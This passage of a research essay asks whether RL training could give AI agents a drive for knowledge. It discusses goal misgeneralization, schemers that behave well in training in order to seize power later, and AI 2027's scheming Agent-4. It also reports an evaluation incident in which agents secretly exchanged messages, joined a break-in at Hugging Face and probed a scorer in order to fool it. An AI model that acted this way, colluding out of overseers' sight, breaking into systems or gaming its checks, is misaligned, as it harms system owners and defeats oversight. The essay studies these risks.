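On that third map, picking up the key adds no moves, since both routes are the same length. A model with no interest in keys would presumably pick it up about half the time or less. On the map without a door, fetching the key usually means a detour, and the model mostly left it. The results fit a mild preference for keys that is outweighed when getting one takes extra moves, although the maps also differed in difficulty. The model reached the goal slightly less often when the third map had a key on it, 71.4% against 75.5%, but with about 100 runs of each, that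 gap could be chance.

Arghal and colleagues only prompted the model, so its taste for collecting keys did not come from training on this task. They suspect it comes from text in which collecting keys usually means progress, as in most games. People write even more favorably about knowledge than about keys, so a language model could already have some taste for knowledge before RL begins.

Long stretches of instrumental work may also shift what a language model says it is doing. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, simulated agents that managed a portfolio with an assigned goal, such as keeping emissions low, after first spending time on an instrumental goal. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was and had another model sort the answers. After longer instrumental phases, the stated goals were further from the assigned one, and the agents' measured drift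 was higher. The weights did not change, so the drift happened within the model's working context. This resembles a small version of Kokotajlo's story, except that a stated goal is only weak evidence of a goal, and starting with a fresh context would presumably erase the drift.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of this should worry us much, because any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests, and many of the known examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems. The criticism is fair for Langosco's networks, which learned nothing about chests beyond how to reach them. But the model that Arghal and colleagues tested had been told in its prompt what the key was for, and it still sometimes went to collect one. Being able to explain why a goal is mistaken doesn't guarantee being free of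 it, just as people who can explain why gambling loses money still gamble.

### Why training might leave an urge

The simplest argument for a knowledge drive is that an urge to look at anything odd takes little calculation, while working out exactly what a test is worth takes a lot. The exact calculation requires an agent to plan for every possible result. With ten possible yes-or-no tests, an agent could choose among 1,024 combinations, and the full set has 1,024 possible patterns of results. An agent that did this before every step would spend most of its ten hours deciding what to investigate.

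Many discoveries are also useful in ways that nobody could have calculated in advance. An agent that opens a few photographs for no particular reason may find that somebody labelled all the foxes as dogs. It had no hypothesis about foxes before looking, so it could not have assigned a value to checking them. If attempts that include some idle looking do better on average, training reinforces idle looking.

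Training may find a simple rule before a more precise one. A rule such as "test whenever the answer could change the plan" requires the network to represent its own plans and how they would change, while "look into unfamiliar things" requires much less. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to use simpler features than the intended goal and to be denser, meaning that the agent meets them more often. Collecting keys fits that description, and so does learning something, which happens many times during a job that earns a single score. When agents plan badly or remember little, selection can also favour an interest beyond the task itself, as Singh, Sorg and their colleagues found with their worm-eating agents.

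Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how AI might be built along the lines of the brain, gives curiosity an even larger role. In *Two subsystems*, he classes an innate drive for curiosity as "plausibly essential for general intelligence", but not an innate drive to be kind to friends. He means a drive that developers would build in, much as researchers did for Montezuma's Revenge, so his view is not evidence that curiosity arises from outcome training. If he is right, though, whether it arises by accident may matter less, because people will have put it there on purpose.

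A drive to seek knowledge for its own sake might be needed only early on. A system that doesn't yet know which facts matter has to learn broadly, and a reward for learning keeps it going when results are rare. Once it can reason well about its own thinking, it can work out that considering many options helps it achieve its goals, and developers could plausibly turn the drive off without making the system less capable. People sometimes learn without curiosity too, as when someone with no interest in plumbing reads a whole boiler manual because the heating has failed.

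### Why an agent might calculate instead

Yudkowsky and Soares make the opposing case in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website. They respond to people who hope that any highly intelligent AI would share human feelings, including delight in discovery, and would therefore treat us well. They agree that such an AI would have to investigate the world, but argue that an animal's curiosity is only one way to do so. An AI could instead estimate the value of information and act on the estimate.

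The fox problem has an answer on this view. We know that looking at odd things for no reason is sometimes useful because we remember cases where it was. An agent could learn the same lesson from those cases and adopt a policy of always investigating a strange squawk from the bathroom, and of checking discoloured patches of soil whenever that takes little effort, without a separate estimate for each patch. It could also correct the policy faster than evolution corrected ours. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were satisfied for a very long time with the idea that an angry Thor throws lightning, and that the far more useful mathematical explanation often bores students.

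An AI without curiosity would also have no reason to give itself any. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a drug that makes you delighted every time you open a car door. You already open car doors when you want to go somewhere, and the drug might leave you standing in the driveway, opening the door again and again. A chess player can protect pawns without being fond of them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, had no built-in instinct to keep its queen. It learned from the results of its games when the queen was worth keeping, and it became far stronger than any human player.

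Their argument is strongest for a mind that is already very capable. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. An agent that does not yet know what is worth knowing has no good estimates to act on, and the case for a curiosity drive is mostly about how a system gets through that stage. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, writing that language models may get "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did", where a terminal value is a final goal. In a footnote they add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts and desires about information, though probably not ones that resemble human curiosity. This is roughly what happens to Sable in their book, so the essay and the story are compatible.

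They expect that a capable AI would then replace its drive to seek knowledge with calculation, which is more efficient. Resources are limited whatever the AI wants, so it has a reason to stop spending them on puzzles that lead nowhere. Whether this follows depends on how the AI regards the drive. Someone who bites their nails would happily give up the urge, but someone who loves mathematics would not take a pill that replaced the love with a more efficient interest in useful theorems, because they would end up knowing less of the mathematics they care about.

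Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes and refuses to be changed into one that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. An AI that valued knowledge as a final goal would refuse to be changed for the same reason. An AI is therefore much more likely to replace an urge to seek knowledge than a final goal of having it, but this does not show which of the two training would produce. An AI that reflects on its urges might discard them or adopt them as goals, and people have done both with the drives that evolution gave them.

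### When training would remove the waste

Which side is right about a particular system depends partly on how often open-ended investigation helps or hurts, and by how much. For example, an extra hour of it might raise an agent's chance of success by 5 percentage points on 30% of its jobs and lower it by 1 point on the other 70%, where the time would have been better spent on the work.

| Rule | Average change in success |
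|---|---|
| Never investigate | 0 |
| Always investigate | +0.8 points |
| Investigate only where it helps, with no cost for deciding | +1.5 points |
| The same, if deciding costs 0.2 points per job | +1.3 points |
| The same, if deciding costs 1 point per job | +0.5 points |

Always investigating scores higher than never investigating, so training reinforces the urge to investigate. Careful judgement does better than the urge only if deliberating loses less than 0.7 points per job, which is the amount it saves by avoiding needless investigation. This is why the bounded agents needed extra rewards, and it suggests that urges should weaken as thinking takes less effort. A trained network can also take a middle course between the urge and explicit calculation by learning to recognize jobs where investigating is worthwhile, with no more deliberation than an experienced mechanic needs to hear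 that an engine is wrong.

Suppose, then, that the network has the urge and that a better rule is within reach. Will training remove the urge? An agent that wastes an hour might succeed in 49% of its attempts instead of 50%. One success in a hundred is easy to miss, because each attempt either succeeds or fails for many other reasons. The push against the urge builds up in proportion to the number of attempts, while the random pushes build up only with its square root, so enough attempts will always reveal a real loss. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, the push is twice the size of the typical random variation after roughly

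attempts needed = 1 / [loss² × p × (1 − p)]

where the loss is a fraction (0.01 for one point) and p is the share of attempts in which the agent acts on the urge.

| Loss of success from the urge | Attempts needed if the agent acts on it half the time | If it acts on it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | about 10,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 | about 1 million |
| 0.1 points | 4 million | about 100 million |

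The numbers in the last column are much larger because an agent that nearly always does the same thing rarely tries alternatives during training, so training provides very little feedback on them. This makes an entrenched habit hard to remove, even when it does some harm.

So training would probably remove a 1-point loss in a model that makes millions of attempts at short problems, unless the habit had become almost universal. If the training consisted of 5,000 ten-hour research jobs, noise would hide the same loss, and only a loss of several points would be noticeable. The urge might then grow in one training run and shrink in another by chance, leaving two similar models with different motives.

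Finer scores make a small loss detectable in far fewer attempts. If the final check measures how many photographs the model labels correctly, and scores vary by about 5 points between attempts instead of jumping between success and failure, a 1-point loss shows up after 400 attempts instead of 40,000. Comparing attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does, also removes some of the noise, because the problem's difficulty no longer affects the comparison.

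Training can also be too slow to remove excess investigation. On average, each update strengthens or weakens a habit in proportion to how much the habit changes the result. If investigating raises success by 20 points and takes 1,000 updates to become established, then undoing excess investigation that lowers success by 1 point would take roughly 20,000 updates under similar conditions, even without noise. Developers who stop training when scores level off may well stop before then.

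Langosco's CoinRun experiment gives a rough check. An agent that ignored coins would lose its reward on less than 2% of levels, because only 2% had randomly placed coins and some of those lay on its route anyway. Training on 200 million steps of play was enough to correct most of this habit. Even if every level took 1,000 steps, that would be 200,000 attempts, compared with the 10,000 that the formula gives for a 2-point loss when the habit appears half the time. Training also included the levels with randomly placed coins from the start, before running past coins could become universal. A loss of one or two points can therefore matter if training includes the situations in which it occurs.

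The keys-and-chests agent had little chance to unlearn its habit of collecting keys it didn't need. Its training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so spending ten steps on an unneeded key would have lowered the value of all later rewards by about 1%. That might have been enough to correct the habit over a long training run, but there were twice as many chests as keys in training, so the agent rarely came across an unneeded key.

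For research agents, the equivalent of a level full of useless keys is a job on which further investigation no longer helps. Such jobs are common, so the comparison with Langosco's agent is less alarming than it looks. But training discourages the wasted work only if it lowers the score. If the agent finishes its model in seven hours and the score ignores time, three hours of private experiments make the loss in the formula zero, and no number of attempts will train the experiments away. Developers who penalize the use of time and computing power, or who set tight deadlines, create the pressure that the rest of the argument depends on.

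Wasteful and useful investigation probably depend largely on the same weights. If the network can't easily separate the two, training adjusts them together, and the gains from useful investigation preserve the wasteful kind. The urge then persists even though every attempt carries a small penalty for it, and the formula is too optimistic because it treats the waste as a separate habit.

### Motives that fit the same record

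In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed what they call the behavioral selection model, which starts from the same idea as the arithmetic above. A network contains many patterns of thought that could drive its behaviour, and training strengthens the ones that lead to actions that training rewards. To predict what a trained AI wants, one should therefore ask which motives would have caused their own selection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three answers:

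- A fitness-seeker has a final goal close to being selected, such as getting a high reward.
- A schemer has some long-term goal of almost any kind, and behaves well in training because that keeps it in use until it has more power.
- A kludge is a bundle of final goals that happen to match what training rewarded, such as flattering the user or passing a particular test.

If all three are as good as possible at getting selected, and there is a single best way to behave in training, they behave identically during training but differently afterwards. A schemer would try to take power when it could. A kludge is much less likely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training, because its goals are tuned to that training.

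A knowledge drive that came from reinforced investigation would most naturally be part of a kludge, in which the agent values finding things out alongside many other things that had earned reward. It would be an odd source of a takeover, because a kludge is bad at planning competently for an unprecedented situation. For a takeover to be plausible, the drive would have to be broader, closer to a long-term goal that the AI could serve by waiting and gaining power. Agent-4 in AI 2027 combines features of both, since its drives come from training as a kludge's do, but it plans like a schemer.

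The follow-up post also lists what the model leaves out. The most important omission is reflection, which the post says might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. An AI that thinks about its many goals may settle on a tidy summary of them, such as "I want to understand things." The model also omits culture. Much of what people want comes from other people, not from selection among their ancestors, and AIs that share memories and messages over long periods could develop new motives after training. The model's calculation of lost success doesn't cover goals acquired that way.

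Others think the search for motives should begin before RL. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and how later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, rewarding investigation might strengthen the features of a character who investigates, such as a scientist or a detective, and that character's other traits could come along as well. Human writing is full of scientists who value knowledge for its own sake, so the network wouldn't have to invent the idea. But most of those scientists also have friends, scruples and some respect for other people's property. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that language models have to understand human concepts such as honesty very early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to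 shape their motives. Evolution had no such concepts to build on, so the comparison with human drives is looser than it seems.

This line of thought makes a final goal of knowledge more plausible and less dangerous than the selection arithmetic does. It is mostly untested for curiosity. Arghal's model and its unneeded keys are about the closest evidence, and the preference there was weak.

### A drive for research tasks only

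Even if training leaves a model with a drive for knowledge, that drive may operate only in certain kinds of work. For example, a model might train on a mix of research jobs, where extra investigation raises success by 5 points, and routine jobs such as filling in forms, where it lowers success by 1 point. If 20% of the jobs are research, a drive that operates everywhere raises average success by 0.2 points, while one that operates only on research raises it by 1 point. If less than about a sixth of the jobs are research, the drive that operates everywhere lowers average success.

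Training should therefore favour the version of the habit confined to research, and a language model can easily tell a research job from a form. If the habit appears in half of the attempts, the formula implies that training needs 40,000 routine jobs, or 50,000 jobs in all, before the pressure against investigating forms clearly exceeds the noise. Training on research alone provides no such pressure, so the model might behave like Langosco's agent when given a form, although a model that learned from ordinary text how people fill in forms would probably just fill it in.

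The confined drive corresponds to what Kokotajlo calls an if-else compromise, in which different goals govern in different circumstances. The network learns its own criteria for what counts as a research job, and these may differ slightly from what the developers had in mind. The word "investigate", the absence of a deadline or spare computing power might activate the drive. An agent with nothing to do over the weekend has no deadline and has computing power to spare, and training may never have covered that situation.

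A drive that switches off also gives an agent less to plan for. People who badly want to win at cards while they are playing don't usually spend the days before a game arranging to win it. Similarly, an agent that wants to understand its data only while it is working on them has no reason to protect its computing power after the job is done. This holds for jobs with a clear end, but if developers give an agent one research project that runs for a year, the drive stays on all year. During that time, the agent would have much the same reasons to secure more computing power and avoid interruption as an agent that always wants knowledge. Agent-4 in AI 2027 does little except research, so for an AI in its position there is almost no difference between a temporary drive for knowledge and a permanent one.

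## What tests of language-model agents show

When investigating helps with a job, an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake behaves much like one that investigates out of useful habit. To tell them apart, a test has to offer knowledge that is of no use. A researcher could offer to sell an agent information that cannot change any of its choices. She could also cancel the agent's job halfway through, let it keep its remaining computer time, and see whether it goes on investigating. She would have to repeat either test on work other than research, because a drive that training tied to research jobs might not appear when the agent fills in forms.

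Scientists have long offered animals information that the animals can't use. The results are striking, but they don't settle why the animals want it.

### Paying to know early

Information is non-instrumental if the recipient cannot use it to improve any outcome. In a study published in 2011, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka tested how much macaque monkeys like such information. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes the design. The monkeys chose among three targets, each of which led to a large or small reward, and saw a cue before the reward arrived. The cue always revealed the reward's size after the first target, half the time after the second, and never after the third.

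If large and small rewards are equally likely, the three targets provide on average 1 bit, half a bit and 0 bits of information. The monkeys strongly preferred the first to the second, and preferred the second to the third, although their choice had no effect on the reward. Birds and some other animals will accept less reward to learn the outcome early.

One explanation is that information is itself rewarding. *To know or not to know?*, a review of this research, cites evidence that the dopamine neurons that represent the value of food and water also represent the value of information. Iigaya and colleagues instead proposed that animals enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and dread a bad one, and that the surprise of a good cue adds to the pleasure. On this view, a monkey wants to learn early about a large reward because it then has longer to enjoy looking forward to it. Brain recordings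 from people in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* fit both explanations.

A language model probably doesn't savour prizes, but it could buy useless information for other reasons. It might misjudge the price or simply use whatever the prompt offers. A test for language models would need controls for this, and could work as follows:

1. In each round, a computer draws a prize of 0 or 10 points, with equal chances. The agent learns its total at the end of the game.
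2. Before each round ends, the agent can buy an envelope. Some envelopes show the prize and others are blank, and the agent knows which kind is on offer.
3. In one version of the game, the agent can swap its prize for a certain 5 points after opening the envelope. In the other version it can't.
4. The price varies from round to round, which shows the most that the agent will pay.

Without an envelope, the agent can expect 5 points whether or not it swaps. If it knows the prize, it keeps the 10 and swaps the 0, which gives it 7.5 on average. The value of the information is therefore 2.5 points where swaps are possible and nothing where they aren't. Three kinds of agent would pay different amounts:

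| Highest price the agent pays | Prize shown, swap possible | Prize shown, no swap | Blank, no swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only points | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants points and values each bit at 1 point | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Buys anything that costs up to 1 point | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over 100 rounds without swaps, an agent that values each bit at 1 point could spend 100 points out of an expected 500. The blank envelopes distinguish this agent from one that buys anything. The researcher should also run the two versions as separate games. If the versions alternated, an agent that suspected a pattern in the draws might reasonably buy envelopes in one to guess the prizes in the other.

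### Buying help at a loss

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models will give something up for information they can't use at all. The closest is probably *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026). It gave seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 2,291 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For each question, the model could answer or hand the question to an expert with a stated accuracy. A correct answer earned 1 point whoever gave it, but the model lost points for consulting the expert, through a fixed deduction and a penalty for waiting.

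At the highest charge, 1.5 points, asking the expert left the model with at most −0.5 points even when the expert was correct, while the model's own answer earned 0 or 1, so asking was always worse. Depending on the model, they still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. A wider comparison by You and colleagues covered 46 models from nine developers, and 16 of them asked on clearly more than half of the questions at the highest charge.

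These models asked for help when doing so could only lower their score. A drive for knowledge would explain that, and so would caring more about getting the answer right than about the points. But both motives should make a model ask more often when the expert is better. A model with no idea of the answer would learn about 0.4 bits from an expert who is right 60% of the time and about 1.6 bits from one who is right 95% of the time, if the expert's mistakes fall evenly on the other three options. When asking carried no score penalty, a model trying to earn points would have asked more often with the better expert, by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6.

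Poor arithmetic explains part of the behaviour. In a separate exercise with stated accuracies and costs, the models read nearly all the numbers correctly and could say which of two was larger, but they picked the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When You and colleagues gave them both expected scores, they picked it 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

Arithmetic alone can't explain the models' behaviour, though. In four of the seven models, a small penalty for waiting raised the rate of asking by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Adding a statement that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, raised the rate by up to 23 percentage points in one model. This suggests that the wording of the prompt steered the models towards the expert.

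The models asked more when they were less sure. When there was no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52.0% in their most confident tenth. Asking when unsure is sensible in most settings, and these models seem to have kept doing it in a game where it made no sense. Similarly, a language model in another test collected keys when no door needed them.

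Training on the scoring rules cut the points that three models lost through poor choices by 59% to 87% on new questions with charges like those in training. When charges were higher than any in training, two of the three models still improved, but SmolLM3-3B got worse. These results are consistent with the argument that training removes a wasteful habit only where it lowers the score.

### Questionnaires and games made for people

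Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground*, gave nine language models a standard questionnaire for measuring human curiosity. The models rated from 1 to 7 how well each of 24 statements described them, including one about viewing difficult situations as a chance to learn. The researchers repeated the test ten times and made small changes to the wording. The average scores for some of the models and for a human sample were as follows.

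| Respondent | Enjoys exploring | Tolerates stress | Seeks thrills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.00 | 3.92 | 4.38 |
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6.08 | 3.45 | 1.58 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.60 | 3.75 | 4.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.03 | 3.88 | 4.32 |
| People | 5.03 | 5.36 | 4.93 |

On self-reported enjoyment of exploring, eight of the nine models scored above the human average, and the ninth matched it. DeepSeek-V3.1 got the maximum score every time, which looks more like a stock answer than a measurement. Wang and colleagues also calculated how consistently respondents answered related statements, on a scale up to 1. People scored at least 0.8 on every part of the questionnaire, but Gemini-2.5-Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61, so its answers are weak evidence of any stable trait.

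The researchers then observed how the models behaved. In one game, the model filled in the missing letters of a word and could look at the answer without penalty. The models looked in 70% to 80% of cases, and people looked in 37.8%. A person may skip the answer out of boredom or to finish sooner, while a model loses nothing by looking. The gap could therefore exist even if models and people are equally curious.

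Another game put the model in an imaginary submarine with two windows. It knew which fish it would see through one, but the fish in the other would be random, so only the second window could teach it anything. All the models chose the second window less often than people did. Llama, the most adventurous, was still 15% below the human sample, and InternLM hardly ever chose it. So models that looked up answers more often than people did also turned down chances to learn something. This is hard to explain by a general drive for knowledge, but easy to explain if the models check answers because that is familiar from text about tests and homework.

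Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models had a stronger desire for knowledge than people. The version that appeared at a conference the next year, *Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), instead concludes that the models' curious behaviour does "not reflect an intrinsic trait of curiosity". The later conclusion fits the results of the submarine game better.

*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) takes another approach, counting the questions a model asks in conversation. In ten rounds of small talk with a stranger played by GPT-4o, GPT and Gemini models asked more questions than people did, and DeepSeek and Llama slightly fewer. A reply counts as curious only if it asks for information, a rule that sensibly ignores what the model claims to feel. If someone remarks that football matches in Brazil have their own rituals, asking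 about popular traditions counts, but saying "I'm intrigued" and then describing the rituals does not.

A model may ask a question for reasons other than curiosity, such as to keep the user talking. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) sorts questions that models asked in real conversations into curious ones and other kinds, and says that it measures curiosity as models express it, not as an inner state. Counting questions, whether all of them or only the curious ones, can't show how much a model would give up for an answer, because the model doesn't have to give anything up to ask.

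### Models that explore too little

If training for results tends to produce curious agents, they should at least investigate when doing so improves their results. Many language models have failed to do this. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested models on the slot-machine problem that Duan's small network learned to handle. Unless prompted to explore, the models often committed early to one of the worse machines.

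A low score in such a game can mean that the agent explored too little or that it made poor use of what it found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the two by calculating the best score possible using only the places the agent had found. In one setting, Mistral Large fell short of the best possible score by 0.33, of which 0.07 came from exploring too little and 0.26 from making poor use of its discoveries.

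By the final attempts, nearly all the models had explored no better than an agent that moved at random, or worse. Only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better. All of them had the most trouble in mazes, where finding new places takes a long sequence of planned moves.

Language models have an advantage when the options have meaning. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that models were worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method, at choosing the best option from past results, but were useful for suggesting which of very many options to try. This fits the idea that what a model learned from text can replace exploring.

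In another game, Little Alchemy 2, players combine elements, such as water and fire, to make as many new ones as they can. Elements that combine with many others open up more possibilities, so something like a preference for empowerment helps a player do well. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared people and language models on this game and found that the language models did not explore well. It used statistical models of players' choices to distinguish those who tried unfamiliar elements from those who chose promising ones.

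Agents with tools can also find something important and do nothing about it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes a test in which researchers placed a solution to the task where the agent would come across it unexpectedly. The agents regularly found it and carried on as if they hadn't. More tools, more time to reason and different prompts all affected how often this happened, but even the best combination did not fix the problem. The settings that made agents most responsive also gave the best results on the original tasks, so training on results should reinforce this kind of attention to some extent. But narrow training on similar tasks made the agents ignore such discoveries more often, probably because practising a routine gives an agent little reason to learn that surprises matter.

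Some of these failures may be out of date, since the studies from early 2025 tested models a good deal weaker than those of late 2026. The failures also don't rule out a drive, because an agent could want knowledge and be bad at getting it. But they are evidence against today's models having a strong one.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that the word "curious" is wrong for current language-model agents anyway. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding learning progress, is one of the researchers. Their argument is that a language model's weights stay fixed while it works. Sampling many answers, or searching through many lines of reasoning, varies what the model produces without improving its picture of the world. They reserve the word for a system that does the following:

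- It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions from what it observes during the work.
- It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the text it was working from is gone.

The most open-ended kind of curiosity also requires the system to choose for itself what to investigate. One example is an agent that studies a new material. A curious agent works out what each of its hypotheses predicts and runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them, while an agent that isn't curious thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in any order.

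This standard concerns how a system works, so behaviour alone can't settle whether a system meets it. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a network might do some of the right computation internally, where nobody can see it, and they conclude only that nobody has shown such systems to be curious. Their standard also differs from the idea of a knowledge drive. An agent with a strong urge to look things up would fail if it kept nothing it learned, while an agent that planned its experiments well might pass even if it wanted the results only for its score.

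### What a model prefers

A more direct approach is to ask models what they would choose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates how much a model values different states of affairs, then tests whether it values some only as steps towards others. The test uses 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%.

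If a model values the good ending at 10 and the bad one at 0, it should value the starting states at 7 and 2. A model whose values fit this pattern treats the starting states as means to an ending. More capable models fit the pattern better.

Researchers could use the same method on knowledge. One starting state might be an understanding of why a machine keeps failing, with a 70% chance that somebody repairs it. A model that wanted only the repair should value this state at 7. If it consistently valued the state at 8, that would suggest it valued the understanding as well. But the model might be assuming that the understanding has some other use, so the description would have to rule that out.

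The same caution applies to tests that let a model pick its tasks. A model that chooses a hard research problem over filling in a form 80% of the time may find research interesting, or it may expect to do well because its training included a lot of research. It may also be choosing what the helpful, clever assistant in its training text would choose. The choice alone can't separate these motives, but changing the options might help. The researcher could offer a higher score for the form and see how large the difference has to be before the model switches. She could then offer the research problem with its solution attached. A model drawn to finding things out should lose interest in the problem, while one that expects to score well on research should still choose it.

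### What agents wanted from a scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large evaluation of its models on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote while they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

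The researchers concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked, more than in stealing answers. They had AI agents tag every reason that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
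| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or access in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In the analysis that assigned each agent one main motive, about 60% were after the scorer and about 30% were after solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the models in the incident, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The figures are therefore rough at best.

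The agents had an obvious use for the information. People who built the evaluation estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to solve in the permitted way, and many of the agents had such a task. They believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and reject any other solution. An agent in that position could pass only by fooling the scorer, so it needed information about how the scorer worked. The agents spent days studying this check, but OpenAI's scorer did not read the records.

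Several details suggest that the agents treated the knowledge as a means to an end. One agent that had organised much of the research lost interest in the break-in when it turned up nothing connected to the evaluation. Another had prepared a program to report how the scorer ran after the agent handed in its work. Minutes before the end, it deleted the program because the agents already had strong evidence on the point and the program might have spoiled the agent's own result. It weighed what it could still learn against the risk, which is almost exactly a calculation of the value of information.

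Some agents, however, gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. This can make sense for a group that wants to pass, though it could look like love of knowledge. An agent that sacrifices a 5% chance of success loses 0.05 expected passes. If what it finds raises the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each, the group gains 3 expected passes. Some of these agents reasoned that their own chances were already close to zero, and many wrote about helping the others. Their concern for the group needs explaining, but the explanation doesn't require an interest in scorers. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had practised working with other agents in training.

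The 44 agents tagged for exploration are the best evidence on the other side. Wijk and colleagues report that these agents often had no clear idea how the break-in would help, but vaguely hoped to find something interesting and share it. In the investigators' paraphrase, one agent decided to do a piece of work for its intellectual value, adding that it might help another agent. Acting on a vague hope can still be a good strategy when every planned route has failed, and the fox example showed that idle looking can be useful without a hypothesis. But a learned urge to explore would produce the same behavior, and the records don't show which explanation is right. Almost everything the agents did with the information was aimed at passing, though, so understanding scorers is unlikely to have been a final goal.

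The first thing to test is whether agents stay interested in the scorer when the score no longer matters. Developers could give some agents a full description of the scorer at the start and tell others that their results won't count, in a setting where the agents can't damage anything outside it. An agent that wanted only to pass should stop studying the scorer in both cases. Agents given the description might keep probing just because they distrust it, so the group whose results don't count would be more informative.

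By Amayuelas and colleagues' standard, this group of agents came close to curiosity, whatever its motive. It formed theories about the scorer, ran experiments to test them, and recorded the findings in shared files that later agents read. The models' weights did not change, but the standard allows a system to store what it learns outside the model. Agents settled too quickly in the slot-machine tests, but this incident suggests that they may investigate a great deal when they have days to work, a shared record and an unsolved problem.

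### Other reasons to seem curious

A language model may ask questions only because it is playing a character who would ask them. It learned that character from human text, which also contains many people who check their answers, and this might explain the behavior in the word game.

Developers may strengthen this tendency by training an assistant to have an inquisitive character. People like talking to such an assistant, and a human study in *What Makes a Question Curious?* found that reflective and exploratory questions from a model can encourage users to stay curious. A model trained this way might ask about a user's holiday but show no interest in a puzzling error message while it works through a list of jobs. If it did show interest, researchers would have to work out whether the character training or the practice on long tasks was responsible.

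Prompts can also produce the behaviour a test is meant to measure. *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?* (2024) tells a model to write the five questions that would instinctively occur to it about a statement, and other models then score the questions. A good result shows that the model can ask good questions when told to. Wang and colleagues told models to act as "a smart and curious student", which raised the accuracy of two closed models on reasoning and mathematics by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points.

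They also trained open models on worked solutions full of "what if" and "why" questions. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 64.8% on mathematics, compared with 54.6% after training on plain solutions. If an inquisitive style improves answers, training that rewards correct answers may reinforce it for that reason alone. The model would then sound curious in its reasoning without wanting to know anything beyond the answer.

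What a model writes about its motives is weak evidence too. Questionnaire answers can change with the wording, and the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read is also text that the model produced. That reasoning is better evidence than a questionnaire because it accompanied real choices, some of which required the agent to give something up. Even so, an agent that cites its score or mentions intellectual value may be repeating the kind of reason it has learned to give.

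Comparing stages of training would help separate these sources. Researchers could play the envelope game with a model before RL, after character training and at several points during training on long research tasks, as Alparslan did with power-seeking. If the model already overpaid for useless envelopes before RL, its training text would be the likely cause. If it began to overpay only during training on the research tasks, and did so even when the game was unrelated to research, that would be the first direct sign of the change that Kokotajlo describes.

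## What an AI that valued knowledge would do with people

None of these tests has found a strong drive for knowledge in a language model. But suppose a much more capable AI wanted knowledge more than anything else. The world's eight billion people would use land and energy and sometimes object to its plans. They would also be among the most complicated things it could study, which some people find reassuring.

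### Why a curious AI might keep people around

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reports that he thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people.

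Musk preferred building an AI that valued knowledge to programming one with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI taught to be good might end up doing the opposite.

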